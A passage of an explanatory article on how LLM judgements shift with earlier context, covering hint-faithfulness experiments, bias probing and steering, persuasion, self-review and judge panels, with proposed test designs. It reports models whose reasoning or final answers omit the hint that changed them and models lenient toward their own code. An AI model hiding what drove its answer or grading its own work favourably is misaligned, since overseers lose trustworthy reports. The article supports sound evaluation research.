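| Unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude's judgements, the models were least likely to acknowledge that their own supposed earlier answer had influenced them. If that is right, reading the reasoning is an especially poor way to detect a consistency shift. But the phrase search and panel gave nearly double that acknowledgement rate, and found that metadata was acknowledged least often. Much of the gap may come from different standards, since a model can mention a hint without its argument depending on it.

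Chance may also have lowered the figure for the earlier answer. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each kind, so the data can't show how many answers would have changed on a simple repeat. Answers switched in 650 of 5,976 runs, or about 11%. If 3% of runs would have landed on the hinted option anyway, they would account for about 179 of the switches, and reasoning that never mentioned the hint would have been accurate in those cases. Removing them would raise the acknowledgement rate to about 49%, still the lowest of the five. The hint's weak effect on answers fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that merely telling a model it wrote something has little influence.

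Across all five hints, Claude found acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, far above the 39% from the Anthropic test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A faithfulness score therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter words the hint and who marks the reasoning.

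The answer also depends on which text the evaluator reads. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classified 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer omitted it, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. Young describes the omission as systematic suppression. The answer format could be a simpler explanation for much of it, because the prompt asked for exactly one option and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer usually won't learn that a hint affected it.

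### Reasoning that leaves out its cause

An explanation can be accurate and still omit something important. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint experiment wrongly counts such omissions as unfaithfulness. A model's answer depends on a vast number of operations, so no short text could list everything that influenced it. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time when it changed their answer. They then asked whether the reasoning had affected the answer anyway.

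One check was to replace the reasoning with three dots and ask for the answer again. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably had little effect on it. For Llama 3.2 3B, when the hint marked the suggested option with black squares, removing the reasoning changed up to 60% of the answers. The share was lower in most other settings, though often above 20%.

A second check separates two routes by which a hint can influence an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let *x* be the question, *x*ₕ the question with the hint, *c* the reasoning written without the hint and *c*ₕ the reasoning written with it. If *p* is the probability of the hinted option, then on average over many questions

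direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*),

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

To measure the indirect effect, the experimenters remove the hint but paste in the reasoning the model wrote when the hint was present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has a 10% chance of choosing the hinted option without the hint. Adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning raises the chance to 40%, and pasting the hinted reasoning under the plain question raises it to 45%. The direct effect is then 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 35.

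With the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though none of the reasoning mentioned the professor. The size of each effect varied by model and type of hint. So the hint changed the reasoning, and the changed reasoning helped to produce the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already settled on.

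This rebuts the claim that a chain of thought is worthless when it omits a hint, but it does little to reassure an evaluator. When a hint has biased the reasoning, a reader can see the steps that led to the answer but not why the model took those steps instead of others. If GPT-4o gave reasons for rating Putin highly after writing an essay praising him, those reasons might well have contributed to the rating, but the essay might still have caused the model to produce them.

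A third argument from Zaman and Srivastava is weaker. They generated 128 samples per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* samples that follow the hint also mentions it:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Here *n* is the number of samples that followed the hint, *c* is the number of those that mentioned it, and C counts the possible selections. For one model, Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one selected sample mentioned the professor hint reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16, which they take as a sign that the reasoning was usually incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its samples would reach about the same figure by chance alone, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. They reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every type of hint, whereas the curves for metadata and black squares stayed nearly flat. But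 random mentions would also produce a nearly flat curve if they were rare enough. The 13% matters more to users, who generally read only one chain of thought.

Their model for detecting mentions was also poor. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real (precision), and it found only 31% of the real ones (recall). The researchers repeated the dots test on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusion.

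### A guess before the reasoning begins

In *The First Impression Problem* (2026), Dang, Li and colleagues report that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they process a question, before writing any reasoning and often without putting the guess into words. When the later reasoning conflicts with that guess, the models tend to go over the problem repeatedly. To test whether the guess causes this, the researchers removed the question from the model's view partway through, which reduced the redundant reasoning, and injected a guess by hand, which changed the amount of reasoning accordingly. They report that the guess still had an influence under each of the several remedies they tried.

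This resembles a consistency shift towards an opinion that the model never stated. However, the reported effect is on how long the model reasons, which doesn't show that the guess decides the answer. A model may keep rechecking a conclusion because it conflicts with its guess, and still settle on that conclusion.

A stronger version of the idea uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information from a model's activations. Even if a probe could predict the final answer from the activations at the end of the question, the model might still need the reasoning to reach it. Someone can predict what total a competent accountant will reach before she starts adding, but she still has to add to reach it. The probe might also pick up features of the question that make one answer likely, such as its difficulty or subject, rather than a decision the model has made. To learn whether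 the reasoning matters, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes, as in the test with the three dots. Even an early decision may be a good one, because a model that has learned a fact doesn't need to reason its way to it.

### Looking for a bias in the activations

If a bias has a recognizable form inside a model, an evaluator could in principle detect it without relying on what the model writes. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such forms in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They grouped biases into four families: errors in judging probabilities and making decisions, errors caused by how information is presented, social stereotypes, and answering habits such as choosing the first option.

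Their initial probes were more than 99% accurate but almost useless. Both the "biased" and control prompts contained something likely to trigger the bias, but the control prompts also began with an instruction to think carefully and rely on facts. The probes had learned to detect that instruction. They worked even in the model's early layers, where it has done little processing of meaning. The researchers recognized and reported the mistake.

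In the revised design, both prompts contained guidance of similar length about the same mental shortcut. For example, one said that similar past cases are a reliable guide to the future, and the other said that they are not. Probes now distinguished the two prompts with an average accuracy of 97.8%, ranging from 93.9% for stereotypes to 99.8% for judgement. A probe trained on one model did no better than chance on the other model.

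However, these probes still classify prompts, because their labels came from the guidance in the text, not from whether the model went on to make the error. The activations clearly differ between "trust this shortcut" and "don't trust it", as they must if the model can follow either instruction. A probe for the bias itself would have to predict which of many runs with the same guidance will end in a biased answer. Without that test, a probe can't distinguish a model that has changed its reasoning from one that has only read the guidance.

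The researchers next tried to reduce the biases by steering, which means altering the activations while the model is generating an answer. They averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction **v**. They then changed the activations **h** at a chosen layer to

**h**′ = **h** − *α***v**,

where *α* sets the strength. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%.

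Steering lowered Llama's scores on 25 tests of general ability by less than one percentage point on average. Qwen's scores fell by 19.0 points when the researchers steered against judgement biases and by 10.8 points for biases of presentation, but only by about one point or less for the other two families of bias. A company that steered Qwen to make its probability estimates less biased might get a model that was much worse at other tasks.

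A control experiment makes the reduction in bias hard to interpret. Pushing the activations in a random direction also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases also worked about as well on the other families. This suggests that much of the benefit came from disturbing the model. The three models in the behavioural part of the study chose the first option on opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, when chance would give about 37%. Any disturbance that made their choices more erratic would lower that figure and count as a reduction in bias, without improving the reasoning. Huang and colleagues also chose the best of 93 combinations of steering strength and layer for each model, with 100 examples per family, which may have exaggerated the gains.

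Prompting models to avoid a bias had equally mixed results. It greatly reduced their preference for the first option but made their answers on judgement tasks slightly less accurate. Gupta and colleagues provide better evidence of an internal cause because they located attention heads by their effect on the answer.

### Persuasion and internal uncertainty

Models also change their stated views when given contrary evidence. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) compare these changes with the models' internal uncertainty. They use Festinger's term "cognitive dissonance" for the conflict between a model's earlier opinion and the new evidence.

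The researchers chose 12 claims about health. Some were plainly false, some exaggerated a real effect, and some were reasonable but stated in absolute terms. Four models rated their agreement from 1 to 7 and gave their confidence. Each model then wrote a claim contradicting its own view, and the researchers showed it that claim with a source and a type of study attached. They ranked sources from 1 (an anonymous Reddit user) to 4 (the World Health Organization), and studies from 1 (a small pilot) to 4 (a large randomized trial at several sites). They ran each of the 16 combinations ten times and took the most common rating.

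They call their measure of persuasion trust elasticity:

TE = *d*(*s*₁ − *s*₀) / (*a* × *e*),

where *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the ratings before and after, *a* is the authority of the source, *e* is the quality of the evidence, and *d* is +1 or −1 so that persuasion always counts as positive. A model that moves from 2 to 5 because of a large trial from the World Health Organization scores 3/16, or about 0.19. A model that moves from 2 to 3 because of a Reddit user's pilot study scores 1. The measure therefore gives most weight to movement on weak evidence. It cannot show whether a movement was the right size, because nobody calculated how much each kind of evidence should count.

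The models moved little on plainly false claims, with average scores from 0.02 for Qwen to 0.26 for Llama. On the other claims, the average score exceeded each model's baseline by about 0.26 for Llama and Grok, 0.13 for Qwen and 0.12 for GPT-4o. The models' resistance to false claims suggests at least that they weren't simply agreeing with whatever they had just read.

For Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could also read the probability of each rating. They measured how spread out these probabilities were by their entropy, scaled to run from 0 (all on one rating) to 1 (equal across all seven):

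*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ / log₂ 7.

They subtracted the internal certainty, 1 − *H*, from the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model says it is 90% confident while its probabilities are evenly split between two ratings. *H* is then about 0.36, the internal certainty is 0.64, and the model has overstated its certainty by 0.26. The researchers also measured how much *H* changed after the persuasion attempt.

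Stated confidence and internal certainty often differed in Qwen, while Llama's matched fairly well before persuasion. In Qwen, larger gaps between the two were correlated with larger changes of opinion (0.18), while the correlation between opinion change and the change in entropy was not significant (0.12). In Llama the pattern was reversed, with correlations of 0.04 for the gap and 0.19 for the change in entropy. Qi and Lerman describe these as two complementary profiles, but the correlations are too weak to support that conclusion well. Even the larger ones account for less than 4% of the variation, and 0.18 and 0.12 are too close for the difference in significance to be convincing. Qi and Lerman also say that they found associations, not causes.

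Entropy alone is not enough to detect a change of view, because it measures how spread out the probabilities are and not which ratings they favor. A model that goes from 90% on "disagree" to 90% on "agree" has reversed its opinion, but its entropy can stay the same. The most common rating can also miss a change. If the probability of "disagree" falls from 90% to 50%, with the rest spread over other ratings, "disagree" is still the most common rating even though the model has become much less certain. An evaluator with access to the probabilities should compare the whole distribution before and after.

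### Acceptable answers and biased choices

Few evaluators can see inside a commercial model, so they often have to check whether a change carries over to other tasks. This matters in research on social bias because a model that has learned to avoid prejudiced statements may do well on tests that ask about prejudice openly, as Banaji's exchange with ChatGPT suggested. Implicit association tests instead measure how readily someone pairs social groups with good or bad qualities.

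Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, gave tests of this kind to ten models. All ten showed biased associations in every category, and the associations were strongest for race and socioeconomic status. Models with stronger associations also made more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. Association tests measure what a model writes, not its internal processing. But here the results predicted the models' choices, which we would expect if their judgement differed, but not necessarily if only their wording did.

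Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the bias in that study. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions in bias of up to 91%, although the effect depended on the model and the kind of bias. Reasoning also affected results on tests about social groups differently from results on similar tests about other subjects. The paper compares this with people, whose considered answers follow their conscious attitudes more closely than their quick answers do.

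A reduction specific to social groups could mean that reasoning lets a model correct a stereotype, or that it gives the model time to recognize a test of prejudice and produce the acceptable answer. The association score alone can't distinguish these explanations. An evaluator could have the same models make the medical decisions with and without reasoning, using cases that don't look like a test of prejudice. If the association score improved but patients' treatment still depended on their race, reasoning would have changed only the model's answers to the test.

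## How to test for these shifts and how far to rely on a model's judgement

Lehr and colleagues varied whether GPT-4o had a choice about its essay, and Cummins and colleagues varied who supplied the essay, but neither group varied both. An evaluator can vary both in one test. The test works for any judgement that slanted text might influence, such as a model's score for an applicant it has just described in flattering terms.

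### A test with five conditions

The evaluator first orders the model to write several favourable essays about a politician and saves them. The model then answers the same rating question in five conditions. In conditions that include an essay, the question comes with an instruction to disregard the essay. The ratings in this table are invented.

| What comes before the question | Average rating (1 to 7) |
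|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh context) | 3.0 |
| A saved essay, supplied in the user turn | 4.0 |
| The same essay, pasted into an assistant turn below the order to write it | 4.6 |
| An essay that the model has just written to order | 4.6 |
| An essay that the model has just written after a nominal choice | 4.8 |

In the user-turn condition, the message should mention that somebody ordered the essay. Otherwise the conditions would differ in what they reveal about the order as well as in where the essay appears. Three differences then divide up the shift:

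content = user's essay − fresh context = 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0,

authorship = essay written to order − user's essay = 4.6 − 4.0 = 0.6,

choice = essay written by choice − essay written to order = 4.8 − 4.6 = 0.2.

The three components add up to the full 1.8-point shift, and in this example more than half of it comes from the content.

The pasted essay serves as a check because a model computes its rating from the text in its context window. The average rating should therefore be the same whether the model writes the essay or the essay is pasted below the order that produced it. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, something else differs between the two conditions. For example, the service may keep the model's hidden reasoning in the window after it writes an essay, and pasting would leave that out.

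To find out whether a model treats its own writing differently from other text in an assistant turn, the evaluator can repeat the user-turn and assistant-turn conditions with another model's essays. If the authorship component falls from 0.6 to 0.2, most of it depends on the model having written the text. The evaluator should also paste the same saved essays below both the order and the offer of a choice, in case the model writes more persuasively when it has a choice.

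Khullar and colleagues used a related control for multiple-choice questions. The model rates every option, picks one, and rates them all again. The experimenters also present the other options as the one it picked. If every option's rating rises equally when it is presented as the pick, the model is favouring whatever appears as its choice. Only a larger rise for the option it really picked indicates that the model favours that option because it chose it.

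### Noise, wording and controls

Suppose that ratings within each condition have a standard deviation of 0.4 and that the evaluator does 100 runs per condition. The standard error of a difference between two averages is

√(0.4²/100 + 0.4²/100) ≈ 0.06.

Chance will rarely produce a difference of more than twice that standard error, so the evaluator could be fairly confident that a choice component of 0.2 was not due to chance. With ten runs per condition, the standard error would be about 0.18, and the evaluator could not distinguish 0.2 from zero.

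However, this standard error covers only the variation between runs of the same prompts. Offering the choice in a different way might give a different result. Suppose the evaluator writes 20 versions of the offer and the order, and the choice component varies between versions with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the average across versions is then about 0.07. With five versions it would be about 0.13, no matter how many times the evaluator ran each one.

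In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) made 12,350 calls to seven models but used only five scenarios for each of six biases. On loss aversion, all seven models leaned in the opposite direction from people, with an average score of −0.59 on a scale from −1 to 1. But results differed so much between the five scenarios that the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 0.03.

The test also needs essays with the opposite slant. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a hostile essay from the user gives an average rating of 2.4. The part of the shift that follows the slant is half the gap between the two essays' averages, (4.0 − 2.4)/2 = 0.8. The midpoint of the two averages is 3.2, which is 0.2 above the fresh-context average, so 0.2 of the original content component came from having any essay about the politician. An equally long essay on an irrelevant subject would show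 whether that 0.2 depends on mentioning him. This calculation assumes that ratings can move equally far in both directions, which is false if the model already rates the politician close to the bottom of the scale.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) split a shift into parts in much the same way. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions: no history, a note that the text was a revision, and a note that also gave the attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from values below 4, so it contained no information about the text, although nothing in the prompt revealed this. The full note lowered the average score for seven of the eight models, by amounts ranging from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

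They note that their third condition added an attempt number as well as a score, so the score might not have caused the extra drop. They recommend a further control with an irrelevant number in the same place. They also calculated their uncertainty from the 20 texts rather than the 185,271 valid answers, for the same reason that an evaluator of essays should count wordings.

### What each component would show

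A content component shows that slanted text moves the rating despite the instruction to disregard it, but not whether the arguments caused the shift or the model simply continued in the same tone. The shift may not even be an error, since an essay about a real politician can include facts that deserve some weight. The evaluator can rule out this possibility by inventing a politician and putting his whole record in every prompt, including the one for the fresh context, so that the essay adds no facts.

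An authorship component means that the same words influence the model more when they are presented as the assistant's than as the user's. A drive for consistency would produce this difference, but so would a habit of continuing a speaker's opinions. The component also depends on how the model responds to users. It will be larger if the model discounts the essay because it distrusts the user's motives, and smaller if the model gives the essay extra weight to please them, though neither has to do with consistency.

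The choice component shows only that offering the model a choice and ordering it to write have different effects. This doesn't establish that the model has a self, because it could give more weight to volunteered praise regardless of who wrote it. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator can supply the essay in a user turn and say either that its writer volunteered or that he was ordered to write it. If the volunteer's essay also raises the rating by 0.2 points more than the ordered one, subtracting one difference from the other gives zero, so no part of the effect depends on the choice being the model's own.

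That subtraction involves four averages, so its standard error is about 0.08 with 100 runs for each average, and detecting a small effect would take several hundred. Even a clear result would show only that the model keeps track of which speaker made a decision and gives more weight to the assistant's. The test doesn't measure whether the model has any stake in having decided well.

### Asking the same model again

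People often check an answer by asking the model whether it is sure. A repeated answer in the same conversation is weak evidence that the answer is right. In the choice experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, when Gemma 3 12B's earlier answer was visible to it, the model changed that answer only if the adviser disagreed, even though about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

A model's second opinion is more independent when it can't see its first answer. When Gemma received no advice and couldn't see its first answer, its average confidence was within 0.001 of the figure Bayes' rule required. Seeing the answer made it overconfident. But hiding the answer also sometimes made it switch answers arbitrarily, so a single disagreement between two fresh answers means little.

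Asking the same question several times in separate conversations helps with those arbitrary changes. If a model gives its usual answer 88% of the time, the majority of five fresh answers will match it almost 99% of the time. However, the majority answer is no more likely to be correct than the usual answer.

The order of questions is also easy to control. An employer who wants both a score and a flattering summary of an applicant should get the score first, or in a separate conversation. When a model compares two candidates, the employer should ask twice, reversing the order of the names, and disregard any preference that changes with the order. Huang and colleagues found that the order of two options determined the choice in 30% of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B.

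### Letting a model review its own work

A company that has a model review its own code should test the reviewer on code it has just generated. Khullar and colleagues found that tests on another model's code mostly miss the leniency a model shows towards its own. A company that relies on such tests may set the score for automatic approval too low. Asking for the review in the same conversation is simple to build and reuses computation already done. Copying the task and the finished work into a new conversation takes a little more work and computation, but it removes the cause of this bias.

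How much a fresh context helps in practice is less certain. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same model look for them. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall and would be 100% for a perfect reviewer:

| Type of review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
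| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The new session clearly beat a second review in the old session, but its small lead over a single review in the old session could be due to chance. Song originally reported a significant advantage over both, but the advantage over a single review lost significance when the corrected analysis left out a run whose records Song could not verify. The design may also have understated the benefit of a new session, because Song inserted the errors after the model had written the work, and models are most lenient towards mistakes they made themselves.

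A model can also wrongly reject its own correct work. In Tanveer (2026), *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, and the original model revised the rejected ones. When the reviewer was another copy of the same model, it rejected 35% of the correct solutions, while gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, rejected 2%. The number of correct answers rose to 58 with the model's own review and to 64 with gpt-oss-20b's. The rise to 64 was statistically significant, but the rise to 58 and the difference between the two final scores were not.

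Having a model review its work in a fresh context removes the influence of the conversation in which it did the work. But the model still has the same knowledge and weaknesses, so the review may still be unfair. An evaluator needs to count the correct answers the model rejects as well as the errors it misses.

### Asking several models

Using different models as judges seems to solve this, but different models make many of the same mistakes. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much independent information as

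*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

judges whose errors are unrelated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one implies the other. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the figure above 2.6.

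When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. The best single model roughly matched the panel on one set of questions (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. This comparison slightly favours the single model, since nobody can be sure in advance which model will do best. Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable readings of sentences that people disagreed about.

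Better models still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The three models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

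Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its independent information from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of cases with trusted answers.

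Slanted text can add to these shared errors. If every judge on a panel reads the same flattering summary of an applicant, the summary may raise all their scores, and their agreement will look like evidence that the scores are right. Each judge should see the applicant's record without the summary or the other judges' scores.

### Trials of debiasing

The simplest remedy is to warn the model. Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o to disregard the essay, but its ratings still shifted. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a stronger warning, telling GPT-4.1 that earlier scores "MUST NOT influence your judgment", and compared it with a prompt that required step-by-step analysis. The model had to score a summary and classify 219 business messages that people had already labelled. In the classification task, the researchers sometimes showed it a wrong earlier label.

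| Prompt | Effect of a low earlier score on the new score | Accuracy without an earlier label | Accuracy with a wrong earlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.43 | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step analysis | −0.63 | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Warning | −0.46 | 74.4% | 74.4% |

The warning did not reduce the shift in the summary's score, but it removed the average loss of accuracy on the messages. Step-by-step analysis increased the shift in the summary's score by about half and lowered accuracy on these messages even when there was no earlier label. On another 222 messages, which an older classifier had got wrong, each prompt doubled the share that GPT-4.1 corrected when the wrong label was shown, from 11.3% to 22.5%. The summary results come from a single text, so they show only that a warning can fail. Leaving out the old score or label avoids the problem on both tasks.

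The effect of prompts against bias also varies by type of bias. Huang and colleagues found a 40.5% gain with option order but a 4.4% loss on judgement tasks. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and reports that more detailed prompts improved resistance in most cases, by up to 14.9%. Because that figure is a maximum, it is a poor guide to how much one model will gain on one task.

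*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts five methods that psychologists developed to reduce bias in people, turning them into examples, training data and instructions for revising an answer. The best combinations reduced average bias to as little as 2% while keeping 90% accuracy on reasoning tests, and they reduced bias by up to 14.8% on kinds not covered in training. However, the biases were social stereotypes, which are usually recognizable in the answer itself and so give a model something to revise. A rating of 5 looks the same whether or not an essay has inflated it.

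Another method is to have the model consider the opposite case. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) applies it to a game in which a model proposes sets of three numbers to discover a hidden rule. People in this game tend to test only examples that fit their current guess. With one prompt, the model has to reverse a property of its last example. With another, it has to look for two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't, so that every result counts as evidence for one of them.

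The equivalent for the essay experiment would be to have the model also write an equally long essay against the politician before rating him. The effects of the two essays might cancel out, or the more recent essay might affect the rating more. An evaluator could find out by adding this as a sixth condition and reversing the order of the essays in half of the runs.

Longer reasoning has not reliably reduced bias. Kraishan gave reasoning models limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and compared them with versions that did not reason. The reasoning models were no less biased, and no model's bias reliably fell as it reasoned more. The limits didn't closely match how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting, and DeepSeek-R1 often exceeded the lowest limit. The results therefore don't extend beyond roughly 3,400 tokens, and trials like this need to record the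 tokens actually used.

Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that went in the same direction as in humans, averaging 0.163. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered that average by 0.015, or about 9%. The reduction appeared in all five anchoring scenarios but narrowly missed statistical significance.

Kraishan also tested escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. All seven models leaned slightly the other way. This doesn't contradict the evidence of consistency shifts, because the commitment was part of a business scenario in the prompt. A model can give sound advice about somebody else's sunk costs and still defend a patch it wrote itself, and an evaluator who tested only with written scenarios would miss the second behaviour.

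### When earlier text should count

Many uses of a model depend on it staying consistent with earlier text. If a user and a coding assistant have agreed to support an old version of a database, the assistant should still do so fifty messages later. If a model has noted a patient's penicillin allergy from her file, that should influence every later suggestion. Removing all earlier text would prevent consistency shifts but make the model useless for long tasks.

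A tendency to stand by earlier answers can also protect good ones from bad criticism. In Tanveer's experiment, the reviewing copy of Gemini wrongly rejected 18 correct solutions. The original model kept its answer in 15 of those cases and switched to a wrong one in the other three. The same tendency left nine wrong solutions unchanged after justified rejections, so it was useful only because so much of the criticism was mistaken.

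Kumaran and colleagues mention that people may benefit from committing to a choice because actions usually can't be undone and planning is simpler when they don't reopen every decision. This applies to a model carrying out a plan with many steps, but less to a model asked to assess a plan or an answer, because the purpose then is to find out whether it was right.

The content of the earlier text therefore matters more than its length. Measurements, sources, instructions and agreed decisions should be kept, along with the reasons for the decisions, so that the model can check whether those reasons still hold. Scores, praise and verdicts that the model could work out again should usually be left out when someone wants a new judgement. An exception is an earlier score from a careful human marker, which may contain information that the model lacks. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in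 which seeing earlier scores helped human raters whose own ratings were noisy.

Marking exams calls for both kinds of treatment. A teacher who uses a model to mark 200 essays wants it to apply the same standard to all of them. If the model marks them all in one conversation, an early run of weak essays might affect the marks of those that follow. The teacher can instead start a new conversation for each student with a written marking scheme and a few sample essays, which give the model the standard without the earlier marks. The teacher can check the marks by having the model mark some of the essays again in a different order.
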